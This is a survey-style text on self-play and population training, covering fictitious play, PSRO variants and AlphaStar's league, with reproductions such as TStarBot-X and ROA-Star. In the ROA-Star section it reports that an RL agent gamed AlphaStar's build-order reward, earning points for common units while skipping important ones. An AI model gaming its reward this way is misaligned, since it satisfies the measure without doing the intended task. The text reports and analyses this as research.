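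KataGo's defeats look more like an unexplored weakness, though forgetting is hard to rule out. When KataGo played without search, the attack that beat its latest version also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a still earlier one. An attack that worked against that earliest version did not work well against the later two. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that different versions have their own vulnerabilities. The earliest version may have been able to counter the later attack, or it may just have had different weaknesses. The game's payoffs didn't make the loss unavoidable, since amateurs can handle the attack, and KataGo learned to beat the original adversary while remaining superhuman. KataGo, the adversary and amateurs form a non-transitive cycle, but that doesn't show that self-play was moving through that cycle during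 training.

The nine rounds of attack and defence show that an agent can avoid cycling and still be easy to exploit. Tseng and colleagues played every version of the defender against every version of the attacker. With at least modest search, later defenders generally beat all the earlier attackers, and later attackers generally beat the earlier defenders. The defender's training data still included games from every round, which helps explain why it didn't forget how to beat earlier attackers. Even so, the adversary that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computation spent on the final defender.

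Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may cause the weakness, because an agent that only plays its equal has little reason to explore unusual positions. Their transformer experiment makes the convolutional design a less likely cause, but they didn't compare self-play with another training method. Later work complicates both conclusions. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two Go networks on a million human games, without self-play. On 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied, the attack's estimated chance of success was 70.44% against a convolutional network and 23.91% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer blocks.

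So a network can have this weakness without any self-play, and its design can greatly affect how vulnerable it is. But the 24 games came from an existing adversary, and earlier defences had also worked against known attacks before new adversaries beat them.

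## Best responses to a population: fictitious play and policy-space response oracles

Plain self-play can cycle because each new agent only has to beat the latest one. The oldest remedy is to keep the earlier agents and train each new one against a mixture of them. Returning to an old strategy then no longer helps, as long as the mixture gives enough weight to agents that beat it.

### Fictitious play

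George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950 as a method for computing equilibria. In each round, both players count how often the opponent has made each move so far and play a best response to those frequencies. The output is the average of each player's moves over the whole run, which is a mixed strategy even though every move is pure.

Wang (2025) works through rock-paper-scissors in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. If both players open with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they then play paper 3 times, scissors 5 times, rock 7 times and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. They never stop switching, but each run is a smaller share of the total rounds, so the frequencies of the three moves even out. After 900 rounds each player has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times, and a best response wins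 only 0.022 per round against that mixture. After 90,000 rounds it wins 0.0022, though the last iterate is still a pure move with exploitability 1.

Averaging the agents of plain self-play would work just as well here, because its cycle visits the three moves equally often, but it fails when the stakes are unequal. For example, if paper beats rock by 0.1, scissors beats paper by 1, and rock beats scissors by 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are 10/12 for rock and 1/12 for each of the other moves. Plain self-play still visits all three equally often, and scissors wins an average of 0.3 per round against that equal mix. Fictitious play finds the equilibrium proportions because each player keeps choosing the same move until the opponent's average play makes another one better.

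Responding to an average also makes the steps smaller. In the disc game with a cost of c = 0.5, full best responses spiral outward because each one moves the agent too far. In fictitious play, the second agent moves the average half the way to the best response, the third moves it a third of the way, and each later agent moves it less. From a starting distance of 1, the average of the first 100 agents is 0.064 from the centre.

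### How fast fictitious play converges

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, but how fast they converge remained an open problem for much longer. With ten moves per player, her proof guarantees only that exploitability falls at least as fast as t^(−1/18) over t rounds, so halving it could take 262,144 times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a rate of t^(−1/2), at which halving exploitability takes four times as many rounds.

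Rock-paper-scissors and the disc game without a cost both follow Karlin's rate. The proof for the disc game is short. The payoff against a mixture depends only on the average position of its members, and the best response lies on the unit circle, a quarter turn ahead of that average. Each new agent's position is therefore at right angles to the sum of the earlier ones, so by Pythagoras' theorem, adding it raises the sum's squared length by 1. After t agents the sum has length √t, so the average is 1/√t from the centre, and this distance equals the mixture's exploitability.

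Karlin's conjecture is nevertheless false. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, first refuted it for players who may break every tie in the worst possible way. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) argued that the conjecture probably holds if the players follow a fixed rule for ties, and proved this for a class of games that includes the counterexample. But Wang constructed a game with ten moves per player and no ties after the first round, in which the rate is only t^(−1/3). The game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time before switching to the next, and each switch cancels earlier progress.

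Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, show that convergence can be slower still. For every integer k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which exploitability shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/k). With k = 8, each player has 76 moves, and halving exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof has been machine-checked in Lean. Nobody has yet characterised the games in which Karlin's rate holds.

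Fictitious play is slow because its steps are finite. Harris proved that in continuous time it converges in zero-sum games at the rate 1/t, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) recounts. Even Karlin's rate is slow for neural networks. Each best response may take thousands of games to train, so a run often has only about 100 rounds, after which the average strategy in the disc game would still have an exploitability of 0.1.

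Outside zero-sum games, the averages may not converge. Lloyd Shapley gave the classic example in 1964, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss or tie scores 0. Suppose one player opens with rock and the other with paper, and both keep their current move when two are equally good. The players alternate winning streaks of 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds, without ever tying, and later streaks keep growing by almost half each time. The latest streak makes up about a third of all play so far, so the averages keep moving. Fictitious play does converge in some other classes of game, including potential games.

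### Past copies in neural self-play

In poker or a video game, players can't keep a separate count for every situation. Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play (2016) therefore trains two networks per player. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning. The other learns to imitate the first network's behavior over the whole run, so it approximates the player's average strategy. During training both players mostly act according to their average networks, so each player learns a best response to roughly the opponent's average strategy.

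A simpler practice is to save old copies of the agent and sometimes use them as opponents. OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones. Each earlier version had a score that fell whenever the current agent beat it, and versions with higher scores played more often, so these games concentrated on old opponents that could still win. AlphaStar's league later used another weighted form of fictitious play.

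OpenAI Five played only 20% of its games against past versions of itself, so it was far from responding to their average, and Robinson's theorem offers no guarantee for it. But even a small share of such games penalises an agent for forgetting how to beat its predecessors. In Hernandez and colleagues' game, training against all past versions with a preference for recent ones still led to cycling, so the right share of these games probably depends on how cyclic the game is.

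### The policy-space response oracle loop

Fictitious play gives every past response the same weight, however bad it was. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a small game between the strategies found so far. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to neural networks under the name policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, or an approximate one. The loop goes as follows:

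1. Start with a population of one or more policies for each player.
2. Let the members of the population play each other, and record the average results in a table, the meta-game.
3. Compute a meta-strategy, which assigns a probability to each member. Double oracle uses a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game.
4. Train a new policy against opponents chosen at random according to the meta-strategy. Because these opponents don't change, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.
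5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2. Stop when it gains nothing against the meta-strategy.

The table follows this loop on rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock alone, with plain self-play beside it.

| Round | PSRO population | Meta-strategy | Exploitability | Best response | Plain self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 1 | paper | rock |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | 1 | scissors | paper |
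| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 0 | none that wins | scissors |
| 4 | finished | 1/3 each | 0 | – | rock |

The two methods match for two rounds because paper is the only sensible choice in a game between rock and paper. In the third round, PSRO adds scissors to a population that still contains rock and paper. The three strategies form a cycle, so the equilibrium becomes the uniform mixture. Plain self-play has only scissors to respond to, so it goes back to rock.

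With exact best responses, double oracle always terminates in a finite game. No member of the population can beat the equilibrium of the meta-game, so any response that beats it must be a new strategy, and there are only finitely many to add. But this may take a very long time, and even in rock-paper-scissors the population must include every strategy before the algorithm terminates. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that in many games the equilibrium uses a smaller share of the strategies as the games get longer.

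PSRO includes the older methods as special cases. It is plain self-play when the meta-strategy puts all its weight on the newest policy, and fictitious play when the meta-strategy weights all policies equally.

### First results with neural networks

Lanctot and colleagues measured how much agents overfit to the opponents they train with. They trained pairs of agents in laser tag, where players score by hitting each other with a beam of light, and then paired agents from separate runs that differed only in their random seeds. On three maps, the pairs' combined reward fell by 34%, 63% and 72%. For agents trained with a parallel version of PSRO, it fell by 5.5%, 8% and 15%. This is evidence that training against a population produces more general policies, though laser tag isn't a zero-sum game and the test doesn't measure cycling.

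They also compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play on Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two rounds of betting. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods randomise. PSRO picks one policy before a hand and follows it throughout, while fictitious self-play learns separate probabilities for each decision, which matters late in a hand. PSRO won more than neural fictitious self-play against weak fixed opponents.

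### Which mixture to respond to

If the meta-strategy weights all policies equally, the population can keep producing nearly the same best response, and each copy shifts the mixture only slightly. If it uses equilibrium weights, a new policy may learn nothing about situations that never arise in equilibrium play. Lanctot and colleagues compromise by giving every policy in the population a minimum probability.

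Responding to the equilibrium can also make exploitability rise partway through training. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, a population that starts with only rock has exploitability 0.1, because paper beats rock by 0.1. Once paper joins, the equilibrium moves entirely to paper, which loses to scissors by 1. Exploitability therefore rises to 1, and it falls to zero only when scissors joins too. If training stopped after two rounds, the result would be more exploitable than the starting point.

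Anytime PSRO, which McAleer and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this by choosing the mixture of current members that does best against its strongest opponent in the full game. With rock and paper available, that mixture is 10/12 rock and 2/12 paper, and its exploitability is 0.083. Adding a member can't make the best available mixture worse, since the old mixture remains an option. To find the best mixture without listing all opponents, Anytime PSRO trains an opponent against the current mixture while repeatedly shifting the mixture towards members that do well against that opponent. With neural networks this search is only approximate, so exploitability can still increase at times.

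Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the problem affects every rule that uses only the population's own payoff table. For any such rule and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or does so only after adding every strategy. The table contains no information about strategies outside the population, so someone who knows the rule can design the rest of the game to make it fail. This can happen even when the equilibrium is a single pure strategy that another rule would find within three rounds, though that rule requires payoffs from the full game.

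Their own method, Global PSRO, compares several candidate responses before choosing one to add. It trains the candidates against different mixtures, one from a standard rule and the others random. For each candidate, it then estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding it, meaning the lowest exploitability any mixture of the members could reach. It keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

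Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Goofspiel, in which players bid cards from their hands for prizes. The table gives each method's estimated population exploitability in the 13-card game after 153.6 million steps of play, averaged over four runs.

| Method | Population exploitability |
|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.046 |
| One network shared by all policies (best version) | 0.132 |
| Extra reward for diversity (best version) | 0.149 |
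| Anytime PSRO | 0.191 |
| PSRO, response to equilibrium | 0.193 |
| PSRO, response to equal weights | 0.230 |

All methods had the same budget, which included the games Global PSRO used for its estimates. Picking one of the candidates at random removed much of the benefit, so the selection step matters. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, responding to the equilibrium worked at least as well.

### Diversity rules

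A population may contain every strategy needed for an equilibrium and still lack many of the game's other strategies. In the disc game, the right mixture of three weak agents close to the centre can tie with every opponent, so no response beats it. Stronger versions of the same three agents would exploit a careless opponent far better, but a method that responds only to the equilibrium does not search for them.

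Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed the rectified Nash response. Each agent that has positive probability in the meta-game's equilibrium trains against the other such agents that it beats or ties with, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. If three agents are 120° apart in the disc game, each moves mostly outward when it trains against the agent it beats, which makes its wins larger. Training against the agent it loses to would move it inward and make the three more alike.

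They tested the rule on 1,000 games of Blotto with three areas and ten coins, and on 500 games of a smooth variant with gradients. To compare two methods, they played each population's best mixture against the other's. Rectified responses won at nearly all training budgets. Responses to the equilibrium and to equal weights performed similarly, and the final agent from plain self-play did worst. On Blotto, self-play slightly beat the equilibrium and equal-weight methods when it could use all its past agents. As in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment, the agents from a cycle can form a good population even when the last one is poor.

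The rule can also miss a better strategy. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth strategy that beat each of the other three by 0.4. It would win 0.4 against the uniform mixture of those three, so an ordinary equilibrium response would find it immediately. Under the rectified rule, however, rock trains only against rock and scissors. Rock earns an average of 0.5 against those two, while the fourth strategy earns 0.4. The same holds for paper and scissors, so none of the three switches. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a different failure, in which the population fills up with specialists that each exploit only one opponent.

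Later rules reward new policies for acting differently from the existing ones. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prefer this to rewarding different results, because a wider range of results doesn't necessarily bring the population closer to an equilibrium. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on 13-card Goofspiel, one such rule improved some versions of PSRO but not others, and all of them ended up performing much worse than Global PSRO. Diversity seems most useful for generating candidate policies, with another test to decide which to keep.

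### The cost of the table and of best responses

The table of results grows quickly with the number of players. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four players each add a tenth policy, which creates 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 new combinations. At 1,000 games per combination, evaluating them takes about 3.4 million games, while training one best response takes about 10,000. With two players, adding a tenth policy each creates only 19 new combinations, which take 19,000 games to evaluate, though adding a hundredth would create 199.

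Liu and colleagues' remedy is to skip separate evaluation games. They keep at most a fixed number of policies, about 30 in their experiments, and fill a rough table with results from the training games. These results are partly out of date because the learner improved while producing them, but they are good enough to identify a weak policy to remove. To avoid discarding a policy that loses often but counters a strong one, they sort the policies into Nash clusters and remove one from the lowest cluster.

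Standard PSRO took 2.6 times as long as this method on Leduc poker, 1.8 times as long on two-player Goofspiel and 6.2 times as long on three-player Goofspiel. The new method also reached lower exploitability in both two-player games, although only slightly lower than the best alternative in Leduc. Liu and colleagues used a different combination of components for each game after finding that the other didn't help, so part of the advantage may come from tuning. Deciding which mixture to play at the end is also harder without an accurate table.

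Training best responses is the other main use of computation, because each player normally trains its own in separate games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) collect one set of games under the current meta-strategy and train all players from it. This worked in Kuhn poker, where those games cover every situation. In Leduc poker, exploitability stopped falling, because a player can't learn the value of moves that are never played under the current meta-strategy.

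Bighashdel and colleagues fixed most of this by having players spend half of the time following the response they were currently training. The method then came close to standard PSRO on Leduc with half as many training games. Sharing games between two players can at most halve the number needed, but the reduction would be larger with more players. Returning to separate training every tenth round closed most of the remaining gap. They prove that this exploration adds an error of at most 2δR, where δ is the share of exploration and R is the range of possible payoffs. At δ = 0.5 the bound equals the whole range, so only the experiments, which used three random seeds, support this setting.

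### Language models as oracles

In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), the oracle is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that writes each best response as a program instead of training a network. The model receives the rules and either the current opponents' code or a description of how they play. In some versions, it then revises the program based on its score. The rest of the PSRO loop stays the same.

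They tested the programs in 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. Playing at random can't be exploited but only breaks even on average, so a good program also has to detect patterns. The table gives each program's average margin of victory per match and its largest average loss to any one of the 43.

| Method | Average margin | Largest loss |
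|---|---|---|
| Code, repeated revision | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Code, evolutionary search over programs | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Language model choosing every move | 193.2 | 67.2 |

One of the best programs ran 32 predictors of the opponent's next move at once and relied heavily on whichever had been right most often. Responding to the population reduced the model's largest loss, which rose to 614 when the model received no information about its opponents.

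Random play would also have beaten the reinforcement learning baseline, so the programs' lead over it is less impressive than it looks. The largest loss to 43 known programs is only a lower bound on exploitability, and the model's training data may have included text about such competitions. In 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, the evolutionary version lost 4.4 chips to a near-equilibrium strategy, while PSRO with reinforcement learning lost 58.4. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether programs can handle games with far richer observations, such as StarCraft.

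### Populations in GAN training

A GAN can use a population of generators by picking one at random for each sample. This can help because a game between single networks may have no equilibrium. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets* that an approximate equilibrium exists if both sides can mix a finite number of networks. They also trained small mixtures with adjustable weights, which scored better on CIFAR-10 than the single-network GANs they started from.

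Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) applied a variant of double oracle to GANs in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*. They repeatedly train a new generator and a new discriminator, each against the other side's current mixture, and solve the resulting meta-game for new weights. Because exact best responses are infeasible to compute for neural networks, they aim for a point where neither side can find an improvement with a limited amount of computation. On synthetic Gaussian clusters, the resulting mixtures were harder to exploit than ordinary GANs and covered the clusters better.

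The ring of eight clusters shows why this is difficult to scale. Since a generator's exact best response covers only a single point, the population needs at least one generator per cluster, and many more to reproduce the spread within each cluster. For photographs the number would be enormous. Stopping each generator's training early leaves its output more varied, but the generator is then no longer a best response, so the guarantees of double oracle don't apply.

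Storing a generator's past samples takes much less memory than storing past generators. CycleGAN, a 2017 method that turns photographs of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras, keeps 50 earlier images and shows some of them to the discriminator along with new ones. This keeps the discriminator trained to detect faults that the generator might return to. Other image-translation methods adopted the technique. Metz and colleagues tried keeping old discriminators instead, but this did not visibly help.

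Full populations never became standard in GAN training, probably because GANs need them less than game-playing agents do. A generator already receives random noise, so one sufficiently large network can represent a whole mixture by using part of that noise to choose between clusters. Gradient penalties and better losses made single networks much easier to train, and a single network needs only a fraction of the memory and computation of a population.

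## League training in AlphaStar

Training against past copies helps an agent remember opponents it has already met, but doesn't expose it to new ones. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) therefore added agents whose only task is to find other agents' weaknesses. They trained the StarCraft II program AlphaStar in a league, a growing population that contains these agents and stored copies of every learner.

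### Why StarCraft II invites cycles

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, put up buildings and train armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units, and every unit is strong against some types and weak against others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, compares three Protoss units (the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal) to rock, paper and scissors. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they often have to choose an army before they know what the opponent is building.

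The difficulty of learning the game makes cycles more likely. An agent that controls ground units well does worse at first when it builds aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. A game takes thousands of actions, with about 10^26 possibilities at each step, so random exploration is unlikely to get past this stage. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to drop strategies that take long to master, and once no agent plays a strategy, agents stop practising how to counter it. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play, which draws opponents from all past versions, did not produce strong agents.

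To keep such strategies in use, AlphaStar's agents first learn to imitate the players in 971,000 human games. League training then penalises the agents when their choices drift from those of the agent trained only by imitation. In some games, it also gives the main agents extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

### Choosing opponents

Uniform sampling from the past wastes many games on opponents that the learner always beats. AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play instead. Agent A meets stored player B with probability

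f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all stored players C that A could meet. The default weighting function, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, favours opponents that usually beat A, and more strongly so when p is higher. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about A's own level. It suits agents that would otherwise lose nearly every game and learn little.

The table gives an example with four stored players and p = 2. DI-engine's *starcraft player*, an open-source reimplementation, uses the same value for some opponents.

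| A's win rate against the player | Uniform sampling | Default, p = 2 | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

The default weighting matters most when only one opponent can exploit a weakness. Suppose A beats 899 stored players 95% of the time and one specialist only 20% of the time. Under uniform sampling, A meets the specialist about once in 900 games. The weakness lowers A's average win rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, so training puts almost no pressure on A to fix it. With the default weighting and p = 2, A meets the specialist in 22% of its games.

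The weighting can also change the direction in which an agent learns. Suppose the stored players in the disc game lie evenly around the circle. Under uniform sampling, their gradients cancel and the agent doesn't move. The default weighting favours the players that beat the agent by the most, who are about a quarter turn ahead of it. The gradient against any opponent points a quarter turn ahead of that opponent, so the agent moves straight towards the centre, where no opponent can exploit it. This works only with small steps, because a full best response would land on the far side of the circle. It also works only if the stored players already surround the centre, since reweighting opponents can't create a counter-strategy that no player has found.

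### Main agents and exploiters

Exploiters are trained to find those missing counter-strategies. DeepMind compares them to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by using particular strategies, without trying to become good against everyone. The league has twelve learning agents, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the three races.

| | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation agent |
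|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 35% current main agents; 50% all stored players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents they can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiters | Current main agents, or past copies of them if the exploiter wins less than 20% of games | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiters | All stored players | On beating every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with probability 25% |

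If no opponents qualify for the remaining 15% of the main agents' matches, those matches are also self-play. At AlphaStar's training speed, 2 billion steps take about 11 hours.

Main exploiters search for weaknesses in the main agents, while league exploiters search for strategies that no stored player can beat. Resetting an exploiter returns it to the variety of human play, from which it can look for a different weakness. Its new strategy may lose to most opponents and still be useful, because a copy of the exploiter stays in the league and the main agents have to learn to counter it.

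Each agent in the league learns an approximate best response to a mixture of stored strategies, as in policy-space response oracles. But the league trains all its agents at the same time and chooses opponents by win rate instead of computing an equilibrium of the meta-game.

Vinyals and colleagues trained each of the twelve agents on 32 of Google's third-generation TPU chips for 44 days, with 16,000 games running at once for each agent. By the end, the league had almost 900 stored players. On Battle.net, the game's official online service, the final main agents rated above 99.8% of ranked human players and reached Grandmaster, the highest human league, with all three races. The agents trained only by imitation had rated above 84% of players.

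### What each part of the league contributed

To measure the contribution of each part, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map, Protoss against Protoss. Each run lasted 10 billion steps, about 5% of what a main agent received in the full run. By default, they used only main agents and split the games equally between self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play. They rated the trained agents against a fixed set of test opponents.

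| League | Elo rating of the main agents |
|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 |

Adding each kind of exploiter made the main agents stronger. It also raised the league's relative population performance, which is measured by playing one league's equilibrium mixture against another's, from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. However, the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full run, so part of the last gain in Elo may come from practice against that kind of opponent. The larger leagues also probably used more computation, because exploiters need their own hardware.

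A separate experiment compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column measures forgetting as the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Plain self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
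| Half prioritised, half plain | 1,540 | 71% |

The mixed method was only 21 points ahead of plain self-play, but it forgot far less about how to play old opponents. Fictitious self-play also forgot little, and no less than the mixed method, but it learned much more slowly. The short runs favour methods that improve quickly, so they don't show whether fictitious self-play would have caught up later.

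The 46% figure also suggests that plain self-play was far from the endless cycle of rock-paper-scissors, where the agent loses every game to one of its past versions. But these runs used human data, which limited how far an agent could drift, so they can't show how much plain self-play would cycle without that data.

Human data made a larger difference than anything else in these experiments. An agent trained without it scored 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Imitation alone scored 936, and adding reinforcement learning raised the score only to 1,020. Penalizing the agent for drifting from human play raised it to 1,400, and using strategies taken from human games raised it to 1,540. Adding both kinds of exploiter gained another 284 points. The league's success therefore depends heavily on the variety of strategies in the human games.

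### Whether the league cycled

Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycling by computing a Nash equilibrium over the stored players at different points in training. The equilibrium gave most of its weight to recent players, whereas old players would have kept reappearing in it if the league had cycled. For example, a copy of one main agent entered the equilibrium when it joined the league on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it.

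About 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league, in which each player beats the next at least 70% of the time, involved at least one exploiter, while about 200 involved only main agents. Some of this difference arises because more of the possible groups of three include an exploiter. If main agents made up a quarter of the stored players, groups with an exploiter would outnumber those without one by 63 to 1, but the cycles with an exploiter outnumber the others by 15,000 to 1. StarCraft therefore has many cycles between specialised strategies, and the main agents largely avoided them.

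This is good evidence that the main agents did not cycle among the strategies in the league. It can't show that they were hard to exploit, because the equilibrium covers only strategies that some stored player already uses. KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence also produced steady progress, but a new adversary still beat the resulting agent.

The main agents also improved against 17 held-out strategies, and the main exploiters did worse against the league as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take both as signs of growing robustness, but the exploiters may have done worse because they had too little time. A main exploiter restarts from the imitation agent and has about a day to catch up with a main agent that never resets, so it may fail even if the main agent still has weaknesses.

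The Battle.net tests don't show how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play, because they weren't designed to measure that. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and each final agent played only 30 games, so opponents had little chance to study it. In a news report by Garisto (2019), the AI researcher Dave Churchill called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program to date but thought it was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen. The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz could also still spot some of its weaknesses.

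DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar* describes an earlier version that beat MaNa 5–0. DeepMind drew the agents for these games without replacement from the league's equilibrium mixture, so he couldn't study an agent in one game and face it again in the next. He later won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to move the game's camera as humans do, but that prototype had trained for only seven days.

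The Battle.net recordings provide better evidence of a weakness. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Grandmaster players in these recordings easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive towers. It doesn't report how often this happened. Agents in the January league had favoured cannon rushes early in training and then discarded them, and Vinyals and colleagues name a cannon rush as an example of their held-out strategies. Practising against other agents' version of a strategy evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle a strong human's version.

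### A smaller league with less variety

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the league with much less computation, for Zerg against Zerg on one map. Their system generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. In a league of one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, the main agent kept improving, but in several runs it settled within days on one of two early attacks. The whole league also used few unit types.

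The resets caused part of the problem because, with so little computation, an exploiter restarted from the imitation agent could hardly catch up with the main agent. The gap grew as training continued. Han and colleagues see signs of the same problem in AlphaStar's own results, where main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agents late in training.

They made several changes:

- Some exploiters started from imitation agents that had received extra training on human games with a particular unit or strategy.
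- An exploiter could continue from an earlier one that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, instead of starting again.
- Hand-written rules taught the main agent a few basic replies, such as preparing defences against aircraft after seeing one.
- A penalty kept agents close to their own previous stored version during the first four minutes of each game.

In week-long tests against the reproduced league, the new exploiters made the main agents clearly stronger. The rules added little, but the penalty brought another large gain. The smaller league therefore lacked more than variety among opponents.

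After 57 days of training, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four human players ranked Master or Grandmaster. Unlike the final AlphaStar, it could see without moving a camera. Nobody played it more than 13 times, so these results are also weak evidence about repeated play.

Han and colleagues also examined AlphaStar's Zerg games on Battle.net. It built only four types of unit against other Zerg players, and the few exceptions were in games against other races. The full league may therefore have had limited variety in this match-up too, though the sample is small.

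### Exploiters with a goal

Huang and colleagues also rebuilt AlphaStar's league, this time for Protoss against Protoss, and found that its exploiters gradually stopped winning against the main agent. In their own version, ROA-Star, most exploiters follow a specific strategy from a set of 193 that they extracted from human games. At each reset, an exploiter gets one of three roles:

- With probability 30%, it starts from the current main agent and refines one of the strategies that win most often for that agent. This looks for weaknesses in how the main agent controls its units.
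- With probability 50%, it starts from the imitation agent and learns a strategy that the main agent carries out poorly. This looks for plans that the main agent has hardly explored.
- With probability 20%, it trains without a set strategy, as in AlphaStar.

The second role also needs a more precise reward. AlphaStar's reward for following a build order let an agent collect points for common units while skipping the important ones. ROA-Star rewards each correct item only until the first mistake, and trains the agent directly on the item it should have built. On six little-explored strategies, exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward never completed the build order, while those trained with ROA-Star's method completed it in 50% to 80% of cases.

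Huang and colleagues also trained agents to predict what the opponent was building and rewarded them for scouting that improved the prediction. Against one strategy based on Stalkers, this raised an otherwise ordinary AlphaStar agent's win rate from 22% to 52% after five days of training. An agent that recognises a strategy early enough can choose the right reply during the game, so it needs to rely less on a fixed plan that another plan can beat.

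The ROA-Star paper compares ROA-Star with its own copy of AlphaStar. Both trained for ten days on the same hardware, and then both main agents played against all the players stored in the two leagues.

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against the hardest opponent | 1% | 44% |

The average doesn't show most of the difference, because the AlphaStar copy won most of its games but lost almost every game against at least one stored player. This supports the view that exploiters can fail because they search poorly, although the copy was trained for ten days with less computation than the original AlphaStar, which might behave differently.

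Huang and colleagues then gave their agent, ROA-Star, the repeated test that AlphaStar never had. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, in two sessions a week apart. The players could study recordings between games, and two of them chose to be paid by result. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one player and drew 10–10 with the other two.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that consistently beat ROA-Star. ROA-Star won at least three of its first five games against each of them, so it must have lost at least eight of the remaining 15 against the two who finished level with it. Its opponents therefore learned to play better against it, but they won far less often than the adversaries that beat KataGo almost every time.

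### Leagues since AlphaStar

Recent projects often use simpler leagues. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (October 2026) stores a snapshot of the learner every 200 updates, draws opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play, and also includes games against scripted programs. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same sampling method instead of uniform fictitious play, because the agent learns little from opponents that are much too weak or too strong.

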